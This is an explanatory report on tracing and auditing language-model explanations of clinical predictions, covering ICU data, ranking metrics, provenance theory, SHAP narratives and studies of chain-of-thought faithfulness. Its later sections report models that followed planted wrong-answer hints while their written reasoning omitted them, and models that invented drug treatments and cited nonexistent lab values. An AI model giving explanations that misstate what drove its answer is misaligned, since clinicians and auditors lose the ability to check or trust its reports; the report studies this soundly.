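# Auditability and source traceability in language-model explanations of clinical predictions

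## What is a clinical prediction, and where does a language model come in?

A clinical prediction estimates how likely a patient is to have a condition now or develop one later. It is normally a probability, used to help with a decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to plan the more extensive operation when that chance reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour.

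Most clinical prediction models take in numbers and codes and return a number. More recently, researchers have added language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text so that they can read or write passages, either to produce the estimate or to write reasons to accompany it. In both cases, the input comes from the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of measurements, orders, diagnoses and notes. A clinician who reads "blood pressure has been low since the evening" beside a risk of 30% may want to find the entries behind that sentence, and an investigator may want to do the same two years later. Whether they can depends a good deal on what the language model did and what input the prediction program received.

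### Two predictions from intensive care

Much of the research uses data from two public competitions run by PhysioNet, a repository of medical data. The first, *Predicting Mortality of ICU Patients* (Silva, Moody and colleagues, 2012), asked entrants to predict which patients in an intensive care unit (ICU) would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of their stay. For each patient, the program had to return a yes-or-no prediction and a risk between 0 (certain survival) and 1 (certain death). The organisers' paper on the results, *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality of ICU Patients* (Silva, Moody and colleagues), reports that the data covered 12,000 adults, of whom 14.2% died.

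That paper also describes an 83-year-old man with a pacemaker and gastrointestinal bleeding. A sample program based on an older severity score put his chance of dying above 98%, but he survived. The organisers chose him to show how hard the task is. A pacemaker, a sedative or a transfusion can push a measurement towards or away from normal, so the readings reflect the treatment as well as the illness.

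The second competition concerned sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) asked for hourly predictions, at least 6 and at most 12 hours before onset. Nobody observes onset directly, so the organisers derived it from two times in the record: when clinicians first suspected infection (judged by intravenous antibiotics and blood cultures) and when a standard organ-failure score rose by two points. If the two times were close enough together, the earlier one counted as onset. The outcome the models learn to predict therefore depends partly on what doctors ordered.

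### How to score a ranking of risks

Papers in this literature often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The second, AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. A common way to approximate the area is to rank patients from highest to lowest predicted risk, calculate the precision down to each patient who has the outcome, and average those values.

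If ten patients are ranked by predicted risk and the second and fifth die, there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one death and one survivor. The second patient ranks above seven survivors and the fifth above five, so AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. Precision is 1/2 at the second place and 2/5 at the fifth, so AUPRC, calculated as the average of the two, is 0.45. The table shows the effect of changing the ranking or the number of survivors.

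| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 2nd and 5th place | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Higher-ranked death moves up one place (1st and 5th) | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Lower-ranked death moves up one place (2nd and 4th) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Deaths as in the first row, but ten survivors in place of each one | 0.75 | 0.08 |

AUROC rises by the same amount whichever mistake the model corrects, while AUPRC rewards the correction near the top of the list far more. AUPRC also collapses when the outcome becomes rarer, although the model separates the two groups exactly as well as before. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general relation. Let *t* range over the risks that the model gives to patients with the outcome, let FPR(*t*) be the share of patients without the outcome whose risk exceeds *t*, let *F*(*t*) be the share of all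 patients at or above *t*, and let π be the share of patients who have the outcome. Then, with E for the average over *t*:

AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(*t*) ]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[ FPR(*t*) / *F*(*t*) ]

Dividing by *F*(*t*) makes a false alarm count for more at the top of the list, where few patients lie above the threshold.

Many researchers prefer AUPRC when the outcome is rare. The organisers of the 2012 competition chose one of their scoring rules partly to push entrants towards the precision-recall curve, because only about 14% of the patients died. McDermott and colleagues dispute the general preference for AUPRC and argue that the choice should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, in their view, a score should favour fixing ranking mistakes among patients with lower predicted risk, but AUPRC favours fixing those among patients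 with higher predicted risk. They also show that AUPRC can favour groups of patients in whom the outcome is common. In one simulation of two groups with outcome rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by AUPRC worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Van Calster and colleagues also object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and leaves out the patients whom a model correctly calls low-risk.

For sepsis, where a missed case can be fatal, I think this objection to AUPRC is strong enough that AUPRC shouldn't be treated as the better score by default.

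AUPRC is still usable if it is compared with the share of patients who have the outcome, which is roughly what a random ranking scores. *TreeText-CTS* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of turning the record into text for a language model. One of the tested methods reached an AUPRC of 0.046 on sepsis data in which 4.2% of patients were positive. Its AUROC was 0.53, so both scores were barely better than chance.

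AUROC and AUPRC use only the order of the risks. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave both scores unchanged, even though no patient would then reach the threshold for treatment. Calibration measures whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. Among patients given a risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome. Neither a good ranking score nor good calibration shows which entries in the record the model relied on.

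### What the record looks like

An ICU record is a long list of entries made at uneven times. Lee and colleagues write each measurement as a triple of variable, time and value. In the 2012 data, a time stamp of 35:19 means 35 hours and 19 minutes after admission to the unit. Some variables appear hourly, some once, and some never. In the first 48 hours, 98.4% of patients had at least one heart rate recorded, but only 54.8% had a lactate and 4.7% a troponin-I, a blood test for heart damage. In the sepsis data, most vital signs were recorded about once an hour and most laboratory values about once a day.

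Gaps in a patient's record carry information. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services and found that those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first. A model can therefore learn from the fact that somebody ordered a test, whatever the result. This makes evidence harder to display, because an absent measurement has no entry in the record to cite.

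Some entries are wrong, and Reyna and colleagues deliberately left missing and erroneous values in their data. Before releasing the data, they also replaced multiple heart rates within an hour with their median and combined two kinds of haemoglobin measurement into one variable. A value in such a data set may therefore represent several entries in the hospital's system, so someone who traces a prediction back to the data set may not have reached the bedside reading.

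Another difficulty with notes is repetition. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) searched 104 million notes from one American health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. These runs made up 50.1% of the text. The share grew from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in those written in 2020, and a little under half of the copied text came from a different author. The method misses paraphrase, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher. Clinicians may therefore copy a mistake forward many times, and a sentence in today's note may describe an examination from last week.

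### An invented patient

The following patient is invented. In the eight hours from 16:00 to 24:00 the record contains eight measurements, listed here in order of time:

| Measurement | Values, 16:00 to 24:00 |
|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 104, 112, 118 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 71, 64, 66 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.8, 2.6 |

Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues get too little oxygen. In this example, the patient's heart rate is rising, MAP has dipped and only partly recovered, and lactate has risen. The example includes only three heart-rate readings over eight hours, but a real patient in intensive care would usually have more.

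### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can be used at three points in the process, which differ in what the predictor (the program that computes the risk) takes as input and in what the clinician can see.

| Job of the language model | What the predictor reads | What the clinician can see |
|---|---|---|
| Read text and output a risk | The text itself: the whole record, a summary or selected statements | The risk and, if the screen shows it, the same text |
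| Extract or select evidence for another model | The extracted items, or numbers computed from them | The risk and the extracted items |
| Write an explanation of another model's risk | The record's data, without the explanation | The risk and the written explanation |

In the first job, the language model makes the prediction. Lee and colleagues rebuilt one such method for comparison. It lists the record's events in six-hour blocks, gives them to a language model, and uses the probability that the answer begins with "Yes" as the risk. For the invented patient, the text would contain the eight values and their times. Their own system, TreeText-CTS, instead gives the language model a short set of statements, such as "minimum MAP is at most 65", which is true for this patient because the lowest of the three pressures is 64. Here a clinician can read the exact text the model was given, but may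 not be able to tell which statements changed the predicted risk.

In the second job, the language model comes before the predictor. In another method from the same comparison, a large language model writes a summary of the patient, a second model turns the summary into a list of numbers, and a third computes the risk from those numbers. A clinician could read the summary, but the predictor receives only the numbers. If the summary left out the lactate of 2.6, the predictor would not have that value. Generating the summary is also slow. The method took about 272 seconds per patient, while TreeText-CTS, which writes nothing new about the patient at the time of prediction, took less than a tenth of a second.

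A good estimate does not require a language model. On the 2012 mortality data, the best numerical model in the comparison, which takes measurements and times directly as input, reached an AUROC of 0.870, and TreeText-CTS reached 0.857. Text is appealing partly because people can read it, but this justifies a small loss of accuracy only if the risk estimate is really based on that text.

That is most doubtful in the third job. Suppose a numerical model gives the invented patient a high risk, and a language model then writes that the risk is high because blood pressure fell while lactate rose. Both observations match the record. But the numerical model's result may have depended mainly on the heart rate, or on the fact that somebody measured lactate twice, and the language model's sentence played no part in the calculation. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age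 of large language models for healthcare*, describe a hypothetical language model of this kind, which would compose spoken-style explanations to suit the user and the setting. They warn that language models' explanations of their own thinking often lack a factual basis.

Real systems can combine the jobs. In TreeText-CTS, one language model writes short clinical interpretations in advance, without access to any particular patient's data. Another model then receives these interpretations along with the statements and computes the risk.

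An explanation is built into a system when the predictor computes the risk from the same evidence that the clinician sees. A separate procedure produces a post-hoc explanation after the prediction by estimating what mattered. SHAP, for example, divides a prediction among its inputs. In *Clinical XAI*, Mesinovic and Zhu (2026) reviewed 97 studies and found that SHAP with tree-based models was the most popular choice for tabular health records.

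## What does it mean for evidence to be traceable and auditable?

A clinician who reads "minimum MAP is at most 65" beside a risk estimate cannot tell from the sentence whether the predictor used this condition or a separate procedure added it afterwards. The clinician also cannot tell which entries in the record it came from. A system can provide one of these pieces of information without the other, so it helps to define some terms.

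A source observation is one entry in the record as the hospital stored it, either a value or a passage of a note, with its time and origin. An evidence unit is one statement or piece of data that a system gives as a reason for a prediction. The unit is source-traceable if it includes enough information for someone to find the source observations it is based on.

### From entries to a sentence

Most evidence units about measurements have the same structure. Let *O* be a set of source observations, *g* a function that summarises them, and *r* the step that puts the result into words. The evidence unit *e* is then

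*e* = *r*(*g*(*O*))

For the invented patient, *O* contains the three pressure readings 71, 64 and 66. The function *g* takes the lowest, 64. The step *r* compares 64 with the threshold and produces "minimum MAP is at most 65". In a verbatim quotation, *O* is a passage of a note, and *g* and *r* leave it unchanged. When a language model writes a free summary, *g* and *r* merge into one step that has no written rule.

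Nobody can recover *O* from *e*, because other readings, such as 80, 52 and 58, would give the same sentence. A traceable unit must therefore include *O*, either as identifiers of the entries or as a description that software can look up, such as "MAP, 16:00 to 24:00". Provenance is the stored record of where a piece of data came from and what the system did to it, which here consists of *O*, *g* and *r*.

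### Five checks on a piece of evidence

The table lists five checks that a piece of evidence can pass or fail. This report uses them to organize the literature, but they are not an established standard, and the papers discussed below divide the topic differently.

| Check | The evidence passes if | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Location | It points to entries in the record, so that *O* can be recovered | Follow the pointers |
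| Recomputation | A stored rule yields it again from those entries, because *g* and *r* are fixed | Run the rule again |
| Support | The entries justify its wording | Ask a competent reader who has the entries at hand |
| Use | The prediction depended on it | Inspect how the predictor works, or change the evidence and see whether the risk moves |
| Completeness | The system left out nothing that would change its reading | Search the rest of the record |

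In the plainest failure of location, the cited evidence is not in the record at all. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, describes a hypothetical sepsis warning system that recommends antibiotics and cites a lactate rising "from 2.1 to 3.8 over six hours". The clinician starts the drugs, the patient develops a bowel infection, and only later does someone discover that the record contains no such lactate values. Trying to link the sentence to its source entries would have exposed the problem at once, because those entries did not exist.

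An explanation can link to the right data and still be hard to audit. Suppose a language model writes "blood pressure is unstable" and links the phrase to the three pressures. The link is correct, but no stored rule defines how much variation counts as unstable, and a second run might produce "blood pressure is recovering" from the same readings. A hospital could make the output repeatable by keeping the exact model, prompt and settings, but the rule would then be the language model itself, which a clinician cannot read the way they can read "take the lowest value".

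A short, fixed rule can produce the same wrong result every time. If *r* produces "sustained low pressure" whenever the minimum is at most 65, the software will reproduce that phrase from this patient's readings, but the readings don't support it because two of the three are above 65.

The statement "Minimum MAP is at most 65" has support, but if the risk came from a numerical model that does not use blood pressure, the statement played no part in the prediction and so fails the check of use.

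Now suppose that the predictor does depend on the statement, so that replacing the 64 with 70 lowers the predicted risk. Suppose also that the record shows a dose of sedative twenty minutes before the reading of 64. The statement is true and the predictor used it, but the evidence is incomplete because it leaves out the sedative, which would change how a clinician interprets the low pressure.

The checks run broadly from easy to hard, but evidence can pass a later one and still fail an earlier one. For example, a predictor that reads a machine-written summary may depend heavily on a lactate value that the language model made up. That value passes the check of use but fails the check of location.

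Software that works as specified can guarantee location and recomputation for every output. Support is harder to guarantee because it depends on what words mean. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, makes this distinction for a system that summarises news from several sources. A language model extracts claims and copies a quotation for each one. Ordinary matching code then searches for each quotation in the source document, and the system drops any claim whose quotation it cannot find. Every sentence in the final summary can therefore be traced to a specific passage in a source, however badly the language model performs. Guan calls this an invariant, but treats the passage's support for the sentence as only an objective, which later steps in the system encourage.

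Guan also lists ways a located quotation can still fail. The language model may misread the passage, or fill in the wrong person or date when it makes the claim self-contained. The system may merge two claims that differ slightly, and the program that checks whether the passage supports the claim may be wrong. The matching code may find the right words in the wrong place. That last error should be especially worrying in health records, because clinicians copy so much text forward. A pointer could lead to last week's examination when the claim came from today's, and the wording alone would not reveal the mistake.

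### What it takes to trace a minimum or a mean

Database researchers have studied the closely related problem of explaining a query result in terms of the stored rows behind it. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of answer: where-provenance, why-provenance and how-provenance.

Where-provenance is the place from which a query copied a value. The 64 behind the statement about blood pressure is a copy of one stored reading, so it has a source cell. The patient's mean heart rate, (104 + 112 + 118) / 3, or 111.3, appears nowhere in the record. Because an average is calculated rather than copied, a system that displays averages cannot link every number to a single source cell.

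Why-provenance identifies sets of rows that are enough to produce a query result. Cheney and colleagues call such a set a witness, and call it minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. In their example, a query asks which travel agencies offer boat tours. One agency offers two, so its own entry together with either tour is a witness. A flat list of all three rows, which they call lineage, does not show that the agency would still appear in the result if one tour were removed.

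How-provenance describes the way in which the rows combine. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as a polynomial in which a sum joins alternatives and a product joins rows that the result needs together. For the invented patient, call the pressure readings of 64 and 66 *m*₂ and *m*₃, and compare two statements:

- "MAP was below 67 at least once" has the provenance *m*₂ + *m*₃.
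- "MAP was below 67 at least twice" has the provenance *m*₂ · *m*₃.

Both statements trace to the same two readings. If the 66 turns out to be an error, we set *m*₃ to zero. The sum becomes *m*₂, so the statement about one low reading still stands, while the product becomes zero and the statement about two low readings falls. A list of sources would not show this difference. Green and colleagues make the point with two query results that both draw on rows *r* and *s*. Their polynomials are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*, so losing *s* removes one result completely and leaves the other standing. (Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for the flat list that Cheney and colleagues call lineage, which can confuse anyone who reads both.)

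The same approach shows that a minimum and a mean depend on the record in different ways. "Minimum MAP is at most 65" rests on the reading of 64, which is its only minimal witness. The readings of 71 and 66 could be wrong or missing, and the statement would still be true. It becomes false only if someone deletes the 64 or corrects it to a value above 65.

The statement "Mean heart rate is higher than 110" depends on all three heart-rate readings. They add up to 334, and the statement is true only if their total is above 330, so lowering any one reading by 4 would make it false. For example, if somebody corrects the 118 to 108, the mean falls to 108.

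Witnesses also work badly for a mean, because a sufficient set of readings can stop being sufficient when more data arrive. If 112 is the only reading, it is enough to put the mean above 110. Adding the 104 lowers the mean to 108, and then adding the 118 raises it to 111.3.

Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, define provenance for conditions of this kind, which compare a summary of several rows with a threshold. Their method considers every possible selection of the rows, treats the remaining rows as absent, and keeps the selections for which the condition holds. The provenance can therefore include the absence of a row as well as the presence of others. For the three heart rates, the mean is higher than 110 if the 118 is present, or if the 112 is present and the 104 is absent.

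Sen and colleagues also show when a program can avoid going through every selection of readings. With ordinary true-or-false provenance, it can decide a condition on a minimum in one pass, looking at each reading separately. If a condition stays true when rows are added, as "at least two readings below 67" does, the program needs only the smallest sufficient sets. For an average, their software goes through all the selections. Three readings have 7 non-empty selections, but 48 hourly readings have about 280 trillion.

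An audit rarely needs that list. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, found a much more compact form for sums, minima and similar summaries. They show that labels on whole rows are not enough. In their example, a department has three salaries of 20, 10 and 15, and labelling rows would mean storing seven different totals, one for each set of employees who might remain after deletions. They attach a label to each value inside the calculation. The total of the patient's heart rates becomes

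*h*₁ ⊗ 104 + *h*₂ ⊗ 112 + *h*₃ ⊗ 118

where ⊗ ties a value to the label of the reading it came from. Setting *h*₃ to zero removes the 118 and leaves a total of 216. An average is not a summary of the type they cover, but a system can keep the total and the count in this form and divide one by the other. With two readings left, the mean is 108.

For the invented patient, a trace of the mean has to store the three identified readings and the formula. It should also record that these were all the heart rates available at the time. An entry that arrives late from another ward cannot falsify "minimum MAP is at most 65", but it can falsify "mean heart rate is higher than 110" or a reassuring statement such as "MAP was never below 60", which depends on every reading in the window and on there being no others.

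### How fine a trace should be

A trace can end at a document, a passage, a time window or a single value. A link to a ten-page discharge summary passes the location check, but the reader still has to search the document. Guan objects to citing whole documents and passages for this reason, and reports that links to short spans cut the time needed to verify a claim by a factor of 3.4. The participants were checking news summaries, so the figure may not hold on a hospital ward.

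For clinical notes, linking to a full sentence or short passage is usually safer than linking to a phrase, which can omit important context. If a note reads "patient denies chest pain", a link that highlights only "chest pain" leads to the right place but leaves out the word that reverses the meaning. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of negation among the persistent difficulties in extracting information from clinical text.

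For measurements, how much data a statement should link to depends on *g*. The reading of 64 is enough to verify the statement about the minimum, although a clinician may want to see the neighbouring values to judge whether the pressure recovered. A mean needs a link to the whole window, because a link to any one heart rate would misrepresent it. Eight hours of readings taken every minute would give 480 values, so a clinician confirming a minimum from the whole window needs the software to mark the lowest one. The choice of what to link matters for systems such as TreeText-CTS, whose statements are predicates, meaning threshold conditions on summaries of measurements over a time window.

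The data set can also limit how far back a trace goes. In the sepsis competition data, a prediction system treats hourly medians as source observations, but each median is already the output of a *g* that someone else applied.

### Attribution and faithfulness concern different checks

Research on language models has two terms that sound similar and answer different questions. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define attribution. They start with a statement *s* that a reader can understand without further context once they know the time *t* at which it applies. The statement is attributable to identified sources if it meets two conditions:

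- The system provides, along with *s*, a set of parts *P* of some body of text or data.
- A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

Providing *P* corresponds to the location check, and the hearer's agreement corresponds to the support check. The sources can be paragraphs, sentences or parts of a structured database, so the definition applies equally to laboratory values.

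The requirement that the statement make sense by itself is strict. "It has come down since this morning" fails until somebody specifies which measurement and which morning. Rashkin and colleagues handle such sentences by evaluating their full meaning in context. They also point out that some judgements need arithmetic. In one of their examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the hearer must judge whether it supports a total of 558. The hearer has to add the numbers and also know that these three films make up the trilogy. A clinician checking a mean heart rate has similar work to do, and a stored rule that recomputes the mean removes most of it.

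A statement can be attributable to a source even if the source is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave judgements of truth and source quality to other methods. If the heart rate of 118 came from a loose sensor, "mean heart rate is higher than 110" would still be attributable to the three readings.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, regardless of how convincing it sounds. It concerns the check of use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call for researchers to separate faithfulness clearly from the other qualities they want in an explanation. They also argue that treating it as all-or-nothing may set an unrealistic standard, and that a graded notion would be more useful. For example, if a predicted risk depended on heart rate, blood pressure and lactate, an explanation that named only the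 first two would be partly faithful. The check of location is close to yes-or-no, because a pointer either leads to an entry or does not.

Either property can be present without the other. If a numerical model predicted high risk mainly because of heart rate, the language model's sentence about falling blood pressure and rising lactate is attributable to the record but unfaithful to the calculation. Conversely, a predictor might raise the risk because the summary it reads contains an invented lactate of 3.8. "The risk is high because the summary gives a lactate of 3.8" would then be a faithful explanation, but nobody could attribute the value to the patient's record.

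In research on summarisation, "faithful" usually means that the source supports the text, and Guan uses the word in that sense. A paper that reports faithful clinical summaries may therefore have tested only whether the source supports them, not what a predictor did with them. From here on, "faithful" means only faithful to the model's computation.

### Auditability belongs to the whole prediction

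The five checks apply to one evidence unit at a time. Auditability applies to the whole prediction, which is auditable if a third party can reconstruct and check it from stored records.

To check a past statement, an investigator needs the old value, the new value and the time of any later correction to the record. Suppose a system tells a clinician at midnight that the mean heart rate is higher than 110, and the next morning the hospital corrects the 118 reading to 108. An investigator who follows the links a year later and runs the rule on the current record will get a mean of 108 and conclude that the system made a mistake, even though the statement was correct for the record as it stood at midnight.

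Investigators also need to know how the system used the evidence to reach its prediction. A screen might show five statements, each perfectly traceable to its source, but if the hospital has since replaced the predictor and kept no copy, nobody can establish how those statements led to a risk of 30%. A purely numerical model that displays no reasons can still be auditable if the hospital keeps its exact inputs, software and parameters, because an investigator can run it again and get the same risk.

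Xu proposes an audit trail with this wider scope, covering the model's origin, the material the system retrieved, the prompts and outputs, and the clinician's interaction with them. Xu says the proposal still needs empirical validation.

Other authors use "auditability" to describe the language model itself. Sugihara and colleagues compare models for extracting clinical information and treat transparency and auditability as one of five criteria. They favour open-source models on this criterion because hospitals can run and inspect them locally. Local control makes it easier to keep the necessary records. But a hospital that runs an open model without saving its inputs or version has nothing to give an investigator, so the choice of model cannot by itself make a prediction auditable.

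## How far can an explanation produced after the prediction be trusted?

A post-hoc explanation gives a hospital reasons for a numerical model's predictions without changing the model, and a language model may then put those reasons into sentences. A language model that makes the prediction itself may write out its reasoning or attach citations to an answer it has already formed. Written reasoning often appears before the answer, but the answer may not depend on it, so this reasoning raises the same doubt as an explanation added later.

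The table lists how each kind of explanation can fail the five checks.

| Check | Attribution put into prose | Written reasoning | Citation added to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | An input may be a learned number with no single entry behind it | The text may mention a finding that is not in the record | The model may cite a passage that does not exist |
| Recomputation | Software can repeat the attribution, but no rule yields the prose | No rule yields the text | No rule yields a citation that the model writes itself |
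| Support | The prose may get a value or its direction wrong | The finding may not justify the conclusion | The passage may contain the right words without supporting the claim |
| Use | The attribution is an estimate, and the prose may add facts the predictor never received | The answer may not depend on the text | The answer may have come from somewhere else |
| Completeness | Small contributions and interactions drop out | The text may omit what decided the answer | Contrary passages may go uncited |

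### What SHAP and LIME calculate

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It divides the predicted risk among the predictor's inputs using Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the predictor could receive its inputs.

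Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs and *v*(*S*) the prediction when the predictor has only the inputs in *S*. The Shapley value of input *i* is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every subset *S* of *N* that leaves out *i*.

Suppose a predictor uses only the invented patient's lowest MAP and latest lactate, and gives these risks:

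| Inputs available | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| MAP only | 16% |
| Lactate only | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

Adding MAP first raises the predicted risk by 6 points, from 10% to 16%. Adding it after lactate raises the predicted risk by 16 points, from 14% to 30%. Its Shapley value is the average, 11 points. Lactate adds 4 points if added first and 14 if added second, so its value is 9 points. The baseline and the two values add up to the prediction: 10 + 11 + 9 = 30.

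A different predictor could produce the same explanation. Suppose a second predictor gives 21% with MAP only and 19% with lactate only, and the other two risks stay the same. MAP now adds 11 points in either order and lactate adds 9, so the Shapley values are again 11 and 9. Removing MAP lowers the first predictor's risk from 30% to 14%, because low pressure and high lactate reinforce each other in that predictor, but lowers the second's only to 19%. A clinician who sees "MAP: +11 points" cannot tell which predictor produced the risk.

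The result also depends on how the software handles an unavailable input. Most predictors cannot run with an input missing, so the software substitutes values from a comparison group of other patients. The baseline of 10% is the average prediction for that group, and a group of sicker patients would change both the baseline and the contributions. An auditor therefore needs the comparison group as well as the patient's data to recompute the contributions.

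LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the predictor on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Suppose a predictor puts risk at 30% when mean arterial pressure is 65 mmHg or lower, and at 20% when it is higher. If LIME fits a straight line around this patient's reading of 64, the line will show risk falling gradually as pressure rises. A clinician might conclude that every mmHg changes the predicted risk a little, when only crossing 65 changes it.

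According to *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), SHAP and LIME show which inputs had the most influence but not what association the model has learned. For example, lactate could contribute heavily because its value was high or simply because somebody ordered the test.

### From attribution to narrative

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that turns SHAP values into a written explanation. It predicts whether patients in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The predictor takes 18 clinical variables from the first 24 hours, such as age, heart rate and blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function), along with numbers derived from the patient's codes in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms. Adding the SNOMED information raised the AUROC of four types of model from between 0.74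 and 0.77 to between 0.84 and 0.88. (Some patients had stays in both the training and the test data. When the researchers separated the patients properly, AUROC fell by between 0.01 and 0.06.)

The explanation takes several steps:

1. SHAP calculates a contribution for each input. The software ranks the inputs by size and uses the sign to decide whether each one raised or lowered the risk.
2. The software combines the 32 learned numbers that represent the patient's SNOMED codes into a single "latent" contribution, because nobody can match them to individual clinical features.
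3. It retrieves related SNOMED concepts, the patient's notes, and a hand-written list of thresholds, for example that blood urea nitrogen of 43 mg/dL or more is a warning sign in heart failure.
4. Ordinary code partly writes the sections that list the main contributions and the patient's values.
5. A language model receives all this material and writes the narrative. Its instructions forbid it to mention SHAP or attribution.

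The sample narrative in the paper mentions high blood urea nitrogen and low oxygen saturation, then the patient's heart failure, vomiting of blood and cancer, and recommends closer kidney monitoring. It is easy to read, but it doesn't mark which findings the language model took from the notes. The predictor never received the notes, so those findings didn't affect the predicted risk and fail the check of use. The SNOMED numbers did affect the risk, but they fail the check of location.

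Chandrasekaran and colleagues had one language model write the narratives and another score both the narratives and SHAP values that had been converted to plain text. Over 30 runs, the narratives averaged 0.849 out of 1 on qualities such as usefulness and plausibility, and the SHAP text averaged 0.504. They call these measures "human-aligned", but no clinician took part, and they leave assessment by clinicians to future work.

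One of those qualities was faithfulness, on which the narratives scored 0.868 and the SHAP text 0.511. This is strange, because the narratives got their information about the predictor's behaviour from the SHAP values and so cannot be a better guide to it than those values. The second language model probably gave higher scores to fluent prose. Mesinovic and colleagues use the word in yet another way when they suggest that a faithfulness metric might test whether a language model's reasons for choosing a blood-pressure drug agree with clinical guidelines. An explanation could pass that test even if it had no connection to how the model chose the drug.

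More mechanical measures gave lower scores. The software checked whether each narrative correctly gave the name, value and direction of every contribution it was supposed to cover. On average, all three were right for only 61% of the contributions. The SHAP values were themselves unstable. When the researchers added small amounts of noise to the inputs, the list of top features overlapped with the original list by only 0.237, on a scale where 1 means identical. This is roughly two shared features between two lists of five.

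The language models also invented facts. A small model wrote that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart and circulation, when the data showed they were not. A larger model was more reliable, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues still found statements that nothing in the input supported, despite explicit rules against them.

### When a language model writes out its own reasoning

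Many language models write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. The steps look like a record of how the model reached the answer, and researchers have studied whether they are.

The basic method is to introduce a known influence on the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

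Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". ChatGPT chose the wrong option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. An older manipulation, always putting the correct answer in the same position, had almost no effect on these newer models.

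If researchers add a hint that changes a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, that is strong evidence that the explanation is incomplete, because the researchers know what changed the answer. Patient records contain hints too. If a referral letter says "likely sepsis", a model could adopt that conclusion and then justify it with heart rate and lactate, without mentioning the letter.

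A second experiment in the same paper tested the reasons the models did give. Each model listed up to five steps and supported each one with a short quotation from the question. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one quoted passage at a time in the question and asked it again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

The other 90% may still have played a part. In one question, a baby has repeated infections, silver hair and white blood cells full of trapped microbes. Several of these findings point to the same rare syndrome, so a model that used all of them could still give the same answer after losing one. Afolabi and colleagues accept that blanking out single steps gives only a lower limit on how much the reasoning matters.

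They also report that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, and treat this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the correction rate is based on only the 8 questions out of 100 that ChatGPT originally got wrong, and its overall accuracy fell slightly when steps were removed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, calls the experiment the closest attempt so far to close this gap in clinical evaluation, but notes that it is small and covers only multiple-choice questions.

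In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They changed a clinical detail in the question, for example by altering the patient's age, replacing "mild" with "severe", or replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever". In one example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", the model still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

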